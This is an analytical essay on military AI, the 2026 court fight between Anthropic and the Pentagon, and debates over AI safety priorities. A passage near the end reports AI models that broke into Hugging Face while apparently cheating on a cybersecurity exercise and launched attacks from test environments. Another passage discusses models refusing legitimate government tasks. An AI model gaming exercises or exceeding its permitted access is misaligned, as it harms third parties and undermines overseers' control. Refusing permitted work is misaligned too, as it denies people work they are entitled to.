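Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", their term for using engineers' terminology but changing its meaning. To an engineer, a safe system is one that doesn't harm people or its surroundings in a particular use. AI developers often mean that a model follows human intentions, or that it can't help anyone do something terrible. A translation model could meet both of the developers' definitions and still mistranslate a message, causing an army to bomb the wrong house.

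Khlaaf and Myers West's best example is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers set the safety target first, then argue that the system meets it. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by using the safety case to set the target. This could let a developer choose a target that its system already meets.

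Khlaaf and Myers West also object that companies offer a model's scores on puzzles and other broad tasks as evidence that it is fit for military work. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than "vehicles" in general. Khlaaf and Myers West say the Pentagon made the same mistake with Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate such models for defence but looked at their capabilities instead of using established safety methods. A new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" then took over.

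The war in Gaza shows how military uses of AI can go wrong. Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, although such models performed poorly in Arabic. The results could feed into other systems that recommended targets. Another program estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone signals, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had no phone. Errors like these accumulate, so if three steps in a chain are each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 86 per cent of the time.

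### How a race lowers the bar

Any threshold involves weighing harm against benefit. If an official believes that falling behind China could cost the United States its security, almost any harm from an unreliable system looks small by comparison. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies use this comparison to justify putting AI into military systems before anyone has shown that it is reliable. The comparison also lets companies decide how many deaths are acceptable, which Starr thought was a job for democratic institutions.

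The history of nuclear power is a good answer to this. Starr wanted limits even though he cared about military strength. He worked out his methods during a real arms race with the Soviet Union, and he supported the use of atomic bombs against Japan.

Khlaaf and Myers West also think that lower standards would weaken the United States. An enemy could corrupt the public data that a commercial model learns from, or extract sensitive information from the model. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. JD Vance called for "reliable power plants" in the same remarks in which he dismissed worries about safety, but power plants are reliable in large part because of safety engineering.

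### What counts as a weapon?

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026), of the University of California, Berkeley, agree that claims about national security have distorted the rules, but they are more concerned about controls on what adversaries can get. American officials have often judged an AI system's danger by the computing power that went into it. Gupta and Reddie call this a mirage, because small systems can be deadly too. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on cheap and widely available chips. A dataset of Chinese origin exists for training a model to find the radars and missile parts on American and allied destroyers, and training such a model doesn't require a giant data centre either.

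Critics also argue that limits on computing power are easy to bargain away because officials never defined the harm they were trying to prevent. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued rules on exporting advanced chips and models. Within four months it announced it would withdraw them, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. That December the administration allowed sales of a powerful Nvidia chip to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. If the original rules had specified a danger, officials would have had to explain why it no longer existed.

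Gupta and Reddie would define AI weaponization by its effects. A system counts as weaponized if someone deliberately uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an "asymmetric advantage in conflict", if it could readily do either, or if it makes either much easier to achieve. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets would not count.

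This definition is so broad that it could cover intelligence analysis and logistics. By that standard, some of what Claude and Defense Llama do for the armed forces might be weaponization, although neither fires weapons. Suchman made a similar point about OpenAI's 2024 policy, which banned weapons but left room for the systems that support them. Khlaaf and Myers West instead describe AI as a tool for supporting decisions or automating work, not a weapon in itself, and say its makers should therefore have to meet the standards for other critical equipment.

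In practice the two pairs of researchers want similar tests. Gupta and Reddie propose checking how well a system recognises targets when its sensors are damaged or an enemy is jamming its signals. Testers would measure how many of the real targets it finds and how many of its proposed targets are real. The second number matters most to civilians. Gupta and Reddie would give this job to CAISI, but admit that such a programme could "crowd out" attention to civilian harms. Critics say this has already happened at CAISI.

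### Weak tests and protection from regulation

The AI Now Institute raised the problem of testing again in February 2025, when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that the British institute would investigate the risks of military AI, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" might clear these systems before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluations, insulated from industry partnerships.

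The British institute has no power to clear a model, but a ministry could still treat its results as reassurance. Khlaaf is also right that it isn't independent in the way she wants, because it relies on companies for early access to models. Its published work on cyberattacks and models escaping control isn't superficial, but it is little help in judging whether a model can tell an army lorry from a farmer's.

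The AI Now Institute also claims that defence ties protect AI companies from "regulatory friction", because they can present any demand for accountability as an attack on the national interest, and that they could become "too strategically important to fail". OpenAI has asked for relief from state laws in return for sharing information with the government, so at least one company may hope for such protection. But defence ties may not give them this protection. The FTC sent OpenAI a subpoena six weeks after ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's portal, and the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market despite the company's defence work. The Pentagon can also switch suppliers, as it has been doing with Anthropic, so no single company is indispensable yet.

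### The companies' case

OpenAI says that democratic societies should be able to use AI to protect people and respond to threats, especially in cyber defence and biological security, where it thinks AI can help the defenders most. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, makes a fuller argument. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the argument deserves an answer anyway:

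1. Autocrats have always needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. Very powerful AI could take their place, running drone armies and watching everyone.
2. Only AI of similar power could defend against this. Nuclear weapons might not deter an attacker whose AI could find submarines or blind early-warning satellites.
3. Because AI helps to build better AI, a country that gets ahead may stay ahead.
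4. Democracies therefore need this technology before autocracies can use it against them.

Amodei would arm democratic governments "carefully and within limits", and allow every defence use "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as completely illegitimate. He finds fully autonomous weapons harder to judge, because they could help defend a country like Ukraine, but he fears that a handful of people could control a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also lists AI companies among the possible threats.

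This is a good argument against a total ban on defence work. It depends on a forecast about AI, but that forecast looks more plausible than it did in April 2025, when Khlaaf and Myers West called the companies' claims about capabilities speculative. AI models have since found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, which are of obvious military importance. A country without such tools would be in real trouble if its rivals had them.

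The argument does much less to show that a given model is ready for a given job. A model can be very good at finding software flaws and still be unreliable at recognising a military target in bad weather. Khlaaf and Myers West are worried about AI that doesn't work, while Amodei's limits mostly concern governments misusing AI. Someone could accept everything in his essay and still insist that an army prove its targeting model is wrong less than once in 400 proposals.

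Amodei comes closer to the critics in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where he proposes mandatory outside testing of powerful models, modelled on aviation regulation. He would also ban fully autonomous weapons at home and place those used abroad under some legal authority, perhaps a court that could switch them off. But his tests would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that makes those risks worse. Aviation regulators spend much of their effort checking whether an aircraft will fail in ordinary use, and none of these tests would check that for a model that proposes targets.

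### Do limits for machines suit general-purpose models?

A gas valve has one job, and engineers can learn how often it sticks by watching thousands of identical valves. It is hard to say what would count as one failure of a language model, which might summarise a report and then translate an intercepted call, and which its maker may replace within months.

Amodei gives a related warning from Anthropic's experience with its own safety rules. He writes that when a company commits itself to a rigid list of requirements, those that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list at all. He was discussing laws on frontier models, but a defence ministry could easily make the same mistake with military standards.

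Khlaaf and Myers West propose setting the limit for the use rather than for the model. Testers can measure how often Gemini is wrong about targets in a particular kind of war without knowing how often it is wrong in general. This works well for targeting, where the task is narrow and the harm is easy to define. It works much less well for a portal where staff can ask about anything, because a summary that someone wrote for a meeting may end up in the file that a targeting officer reads.

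The deliberate attackers that Qi and colleagues warned about are a harder problem, because the nuclear calculation covers only accidents. If an enemy learned that a certain pattern of paint made the model mistake an ambulance for a rocket launcher, 12,000 clean test cases would provide very little assurance. Testers would have to spend part of their time trying to fool the model, even after the army had started to use it.

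The Pentagon could still use AI without waiting for a perfect standard. Officials could let a model draft letters and sort invoices now, but not use it for targeting until they had published an error limit and shown that the model met it.

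## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the Trump administration tried to exclude the company from all government work. The dispute is evidence against the view that military money always weakens a company's limits, because Anthropic kept these two despite serious harm to its business. But they were the only two left from a longer list, and the Pentagon got around them by turning to other suppliers.

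### From "any lawful use" to the designations

Anthropic was an established defence supplier before the dispute began. Federal judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch the strike itself.

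In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's general AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to all suppliers by telling officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. He did so in a memorandum with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The term lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the company's own policy forbids it.

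Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his reasons for the two exclusions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He thought AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law wasn't enough. On weapons, he thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

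Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that its products threaten national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the Pentagon could not do without it.

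On 26 February, Amodei wrote publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted, though he accepted that the military makes military decisions.

The next afternoon Donald Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Just over an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and ordered the designation. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a manufacturer that sells boots to the military from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

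The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026). OpenAI's published limits on mass domestic surveillance and the use of force are, on paper, close to those Anthropic wanted. It seems odd that the Pentagon would sign with OpenAI and punish Anthropic when their limits were so similar.

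The wording of OpenAI's limits may partly explain why the Pentagon accepted them. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons already calls for "appropriate" levels of human judgment, so OpenAI's condition of "appropriate human judgment" may add little. Its limit on "mass domestic surveillance" could also restrict little, because the Pentagon doesn't count buying Americans' location data from brokers as surveillance. If the Pentagon's interpretation of these limits holds, they are compatible with "any lawful use".

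Amodei was much harsher, calling the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his description deserves some scepticism. Lin's ruling suggests another explanation, that the administration minded Anthropic's public criticism more than its contract terms.

### Two laws, two courts

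Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress sends challenges under them to different courts, so Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. The laws look alike but differ in a few words that turned out to matter a great deal:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence measure that Congress passed after a 2010 Senate report on attacks through suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
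| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

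Under both laws the secretary must find that an exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In its order, quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

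### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin considered Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation together. To prove First Amendment retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech.

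The government's own words made the third point fairly easy to prove. Michael had written that the risk rose as Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had tolerated the two exclusions for two years while giving Anthropic high security clearances. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement.

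Government lawyers replied that a silent refusal would have led to the same assessment. But they also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract, and Lin took this as an admission that signing on 27 February wouldn't have removed the supposed risk.

She also thought the government didn't act as if it feared that Anthropic might sabotage the military. If officials truly believed that, Michael's friendly email of 4 March is hard to explain. So are the April talks between Amodei and the White House about working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model that the NSA had begun to use, according to news reports.

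The technical case for the designation failed during the lawsuit. Michael had warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behaviour mid-operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, can't see what anyone asks it, and can replace it only with a new model that the Pentagon tests first. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that many defence suppliers could do the same, and that section 3252 concerns covert attacks by adversaries, not a supplier openly insisting on a contract term.

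Officials had also skipped required steps. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he listed none in his six identical letters. He also barred contractors from doing other business with Anthropic, which the government conceded he had no legal authority to do.

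Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, though she rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law very broadly. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, the law covered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", because neither word requires a bad motive.

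Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work as needed. He relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and on a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad.

On free speech, Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it favoured regulating AI. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. The 2018 law lets the secretary delay that notice for an urgent national security reason.

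Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of the statute. She used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, along with the law's history in Congress, and concluded that it was aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

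### Can both rulings be right?

The statutes can be read in more than one way. One refers to an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, which suggests an enemy. The 2018 law refers to "any person" who might "manipulate" one, which could include a stubborn supplier. Henderson's narrower reading still seems more natural, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and people don't usually describe a published licence condition as manipulation.

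The two courts' accounts of the facts also conflict less than they seem to. Lin found that Anthropic's two exclusions were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them on Claude Gov. Katsas was writing more broadly about the values and refusals that Anthropic trains into its models. That training could lead a model to refuse a military task even if nobody at Anthropic knew about the task.

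Built-in refusals are a real problem for an army, but they aren't unique to Anthropic. Lin discussed one case in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. OpenAI's models also refuse requests, which is presumably why the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". If refusals make a supplier a security risk, the military will have trouble finding a large AI company that doesn't pose one.

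The rulings on free speech are much harder to reconcile, since they concern the same secretary's decisions on the same day. Katsas has a point, because Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, and he would probably have taken no action against Anthropic if it had signed. But the refused term mainly explains why the Pentagon wanted to replace Claude, not why Hegseth told the whole defence industry to drop the company even for unrelated work, or why the president told civilian agencies to drop it too. Lin reviewed those measures and the D.C. Circuit did not, and they look much more like punishment than the exclusion Katsas reviewed does.

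The dispute fits securitization theory better than Britain's renaming of its institute does. Hegseth declared a national security threat and used that claim to skip the ordinary procedures for excluding a contractor, which give the company a chance to respond. Lin rejected the claim, but the D.C. Circuit accepted it.

### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

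The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are few to predict from, and full rehearings are rare.

For now, each side has won something. Lin's ruling lets civilian agencies use Claude and lets contractors buy it for work unrelated to the military. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

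### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that a private company shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. Officers answer to an elected president and to the Congress that writes the laws, but nobody elected Amodei. The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed, writing that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Many civil libertarians would accept the principle in other circumstances, because they don't generally want arms companies to decide how a country fights.

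The argument also has a practical side. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders offered to make exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon called the company in real time for permission. If dozens of armed drones and small boats approached a warship at night, faster than the crew could respond, the captain might want a model to direct the defensive fire. Some of the boats might have people aboard, so this could count as lethal autonomous warfare, and the captain would have to call Anthropic to find out. Anthropic presumably meant the offer to be flexible, but an officer would understandably hate having to ask for permission during an attack.

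Distrust later grew when an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael took this as the company questioning a use that its contract clearly allowed. Lin noted that nothing in the record shows what the executive was worried about. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and the company did nothing to stop the operation. Even so, a commander would not want to wonder during an operation whether Anthropic approved.

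The government's lawyers also told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't check them as it would check hardware. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas and Rao had made similar remarks at their own hearing in May, where Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". The government argued that ending its own purchases wouldn't be enough, because other contractors might supply products containing Claude.

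Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government, criticized Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute. He objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created by a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses". But he agreed with her that the words "national security" shouldn't end judicial review, and he accepted that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business".

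These arguments give the Pentagon good reason to buy from someone else. It can reasonably want a supplier that accepts its terms, and it can write contracts that forbid contractors from putting Claude into military systems. But the arguments don't show that Anthropic might sabotage anything. The opacity argument supports Anthropic in one respect, since a commander who can't tell how a model will behave has a strong reason not to let it choose whom to kill.

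The strongest part of the case is the risk of dependence. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so it evidently couldn't replace them immediately, and a supplier that is hard to replace has bargaining power. The usual remedy is to keep several suppliers, and the Pentagon already had contracts with three others.

### Who took Anthropic's side?

The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, civil-liberties groups that might normally distrust an intelligence contractor, filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic's challenge in the D.C. Circuit. Both had already criticised existing limits on national security agencies as too weak. Amodei refused to treat "lawful" as a sufficient limit on surveillance for essentially the same reason.

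EFF joined the Cato Institute, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and others in arguing that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Guariglia (2026) gives EFF's view that companies shouldn't face penalties for not wanting to carry out mass surveillance of people in the United States. He welcomed Lin's decision but pointed out that she had left open whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

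Lin's ruling protected what Anthropic said about its limits, and that public argument was the core of the case. Another company that refused the same term quietly might have no retaliation claim, even though its refusal would protect people's privacy just as much.

Other briefs for Anthropic came from retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic moral theologians and the former defence secretary Leon Panetta. Thayer's was the only outside brief for the government that the D.C. Circuit listed. The range of Anthropic's supporters shows that the objection to Hegseth's methods went well beyond people who dislike defence work, but their briefs didn't persuade the majority, and their number doesn't show that Anthropic was right.

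Staff of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities, although their employers compete with Anthropic and stood to gain from its exclusion. In Lin's court, 38 people who work on AI argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among those best placed to understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse".

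Framing their argument in terms of free speech can hide its practical side. When Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, he gave it information that any buyer of dangerous equipment needs. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West had complained that AI companies oversell their models to the military, but in this case Anthropic warned about its own product. If a company is publicly denounced and loses its contract for giving such a warning, engineers at other companies will be more careful about what they put in writing.

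### What Anthropic's refusal left out

Anthropic risked a great deal for its two exclusions. It estimated that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about being associated with it. The charge that defence work binds companies to the state's aims is therefore too strong if it means that companies can never refuse.

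But critics can also find much support in the record. Defence work had led Anthropic to loosen its limits considerably before it refused to concede more. It had already written the Pentagon a looser policy than the one for its ordinary customers, and in the negotiations it offered to give up most of the remaining restrictions.

The remaining exclusions were also narrow. The exclusion for "mass surveillance of Americans" doesn't cover anyone else, and Anthropic explicitly allowed some foreign intelligence work. The one for "lethal autonomous warfare" doesn't cover a model that proposes targets for officers to approve. An army could use Claude to suggest 1,000 targets a year, with a tired officer accepting nearly all of them, and stay within Anthropic's terms. The safety of civilians near those targets would then depend more on the model's error rate than on the officer's formal approval.

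The limit on weapons might not have lasted either. Amodei explained it by saying that such uses were beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do", which leaves room to drop the limit when the technology improves. That reasoning is sensible as engineering, but it is much less reassuring to people who think a machine should never decide to kill someone, however accurate it is.

Anthropic also kept seeking government work. In the month after it sued, it briefed officials on Mythos and offered agencies access, and after Lin's ruling it said it wanted to help the government use AI for national security. This was consistent with Amodei's long-standing argument that democracies need this technology, but it hardly makes the company an opponent of military AI.

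### Can a company's policy protect civil liberties?

Suppose the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, and an intelligence agency had then used Claude to write the profile of the nurse who went to the immigration rally. The contract would have done very little for her:

- Anthropic would not have known, because it can't see what the Pentagon asks its models.
- The agency could have denied that its work was surveillance, on the grounds that it had bought the records legally.
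- She wasn't a party to the contract, so she would have had no obvious way to enforce it, even if she had somehow learned about the profile.
- If Anthropic had found out and ended the contract, the agency could have given the same records to another company's model.

While Congress leaves the law unchanged, a contract or a company's refusal is still better than nothing. Officials who have signed a clause against mass surveillance may hesitate to break it, and their lawyers may advise them not to. The dispute over this clause also made the public aware of which options the Pentagon wanted to keep open, which years of reports on data brokers had largely failed to do.

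A company's usage policy is a poor substitute for legislation. The company can change it at any time, as OpenAI did in January 2024, and may do so for commercial reasons unrelated to rights. It can also set limits that its current supporters would dislike. Anthropic was free to refuse to help with surveillance, but another company would be equally free to refuse to serve an agency that enforces civil rights law.

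Hegseth wrote that the president and "the American people alone" would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He was right that Amodei shouldn't decide how much the government may learn about its citizens, but that doesn't mean Hegseth should. Congress could ban every agency from buying data about citizens, as EFF and others want, whichever company's model the agency used.

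Until then, the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes private limits even less dependable, because a restriction that a Pentagon supplier openly enforces could become the legal basis for excluding it. Trade associations told Lin that government contractors already feared similar treatment. Some of those contractors will probably decide it is safest to ask for no restrictions.

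## How have AI safety researchers answered the critics?

AI safety researchers have seldom replied directly to the complaint that governments used security as a reason to leave out bias. Most of their published replies address an older accusation, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms already happening. No researcher at the British institute seems to have answered Michael Birtwistle or Andrew Dudfield in public; the replies came from Peter Kyle and Ian Hogarth. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, published an essay, *Why I joined AISI*, but he wrote it before the institute was renamed, to persuade other technical people to follow him into government.

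Still, researchers and advocates have given five answers that bear on the security turn, though these don't form a single position. Anyone who thinks safety includes fairness, for instance, can't easily defend an institute for dropping fairness. Some people in AI safety also criticize those who welcomed the language of national security.

### Grave risks and specialised bodies

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and appealed to the ordinary risk-management rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If an attack that would kill a million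 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the average toll is a thousand deaths a year, even though nobody would die in most years.

Price's rule is a reason for somebody to watch for catastrophes, but the case for a specialised public body also depends on expertise. Checking whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes biologists and secure laboratories, and a body that also had to handle hiring tools and chatbots for children might do all three jobs badly.

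Events in 2026 made the danger easier to believe in. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht recounts in *Locked Down* that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had no instructions to do so, and was apparently trying to cheat on a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's models launched attacks from inside the British institute's testing environment. Anthropic also disclosed four break-ins during other cybersecurity tests, in which testers had told the models that they were in a simulation but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

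These incidents support the argument about skill. Few public bodies employ people who could have investigated the Hugging Face attack as METR and Redwood Research did.

These incidents are weaker evidence for a remit focused on hostile actors. The models caused the trouble during tests by some of the more safety-conscious developers, with no spy or criminal gang involved, so an institute that looked only for human wrongdoers would have missed it. The damage was also small compared with the catastrophes Price had in mind, although a model that can break into a company by mistake could presumably do much worse for someone who meant harm.

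The critics reply that harm can be grave without being sudden. In his statement to The Independent, Birtwistle cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. The Dutch case was presumably the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Many of them fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. No single decision was catastrophic, but together they probably hurt more people than all the AI break-ins of 2026.

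Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West have a different objection. Price's rule needs at least a rough idea of how likely the disaster is. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that "a surfeit of hype" and a lack of clear definitions make it hard to establish how far to trust AI systems. If nobody can estimate the likelihood of a disaster, the most attention goes to whoever imagines the worst one.

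A specialised body is easy to defend when another body handles everything else. In Britain, nobody took over testing general-purpose models for bias. The severity of other risks therefore justifies the institute's work but not the gap it left. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how such gaps can arise when the two camps agree that "you handle fairness, we handle alignment" and neither takes on the problems that belong to both.

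### The crowding-out experiments

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch have made versions of the argument in the *Nature* editorial. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) wrote it out as a set of premises so that they could check each one. On their reconstruction, discussion of existential risk, which they take to mean the risk of human extinction, has four effects:

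- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy and ask to regulate themselves.
- AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their proposed laws on future AI.

If it does all this, the argument continues, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that it causes the first effect. Funding for generative AI had risen nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and extra money could also pay for work on present harms. The executives had signed the best-known statement on extinction risk, but so had many academics and campaigners with no such commercial interest.

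Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether existential risk narratives distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments they ran with 10,800 people in 2024. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

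One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

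The existential-risk headlines changed the ratings as follows:

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

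After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, the only results that remained statistically significant were the two in the first row and the February result in the second. Reading about extinction made participants think AI was more capable of causing it, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

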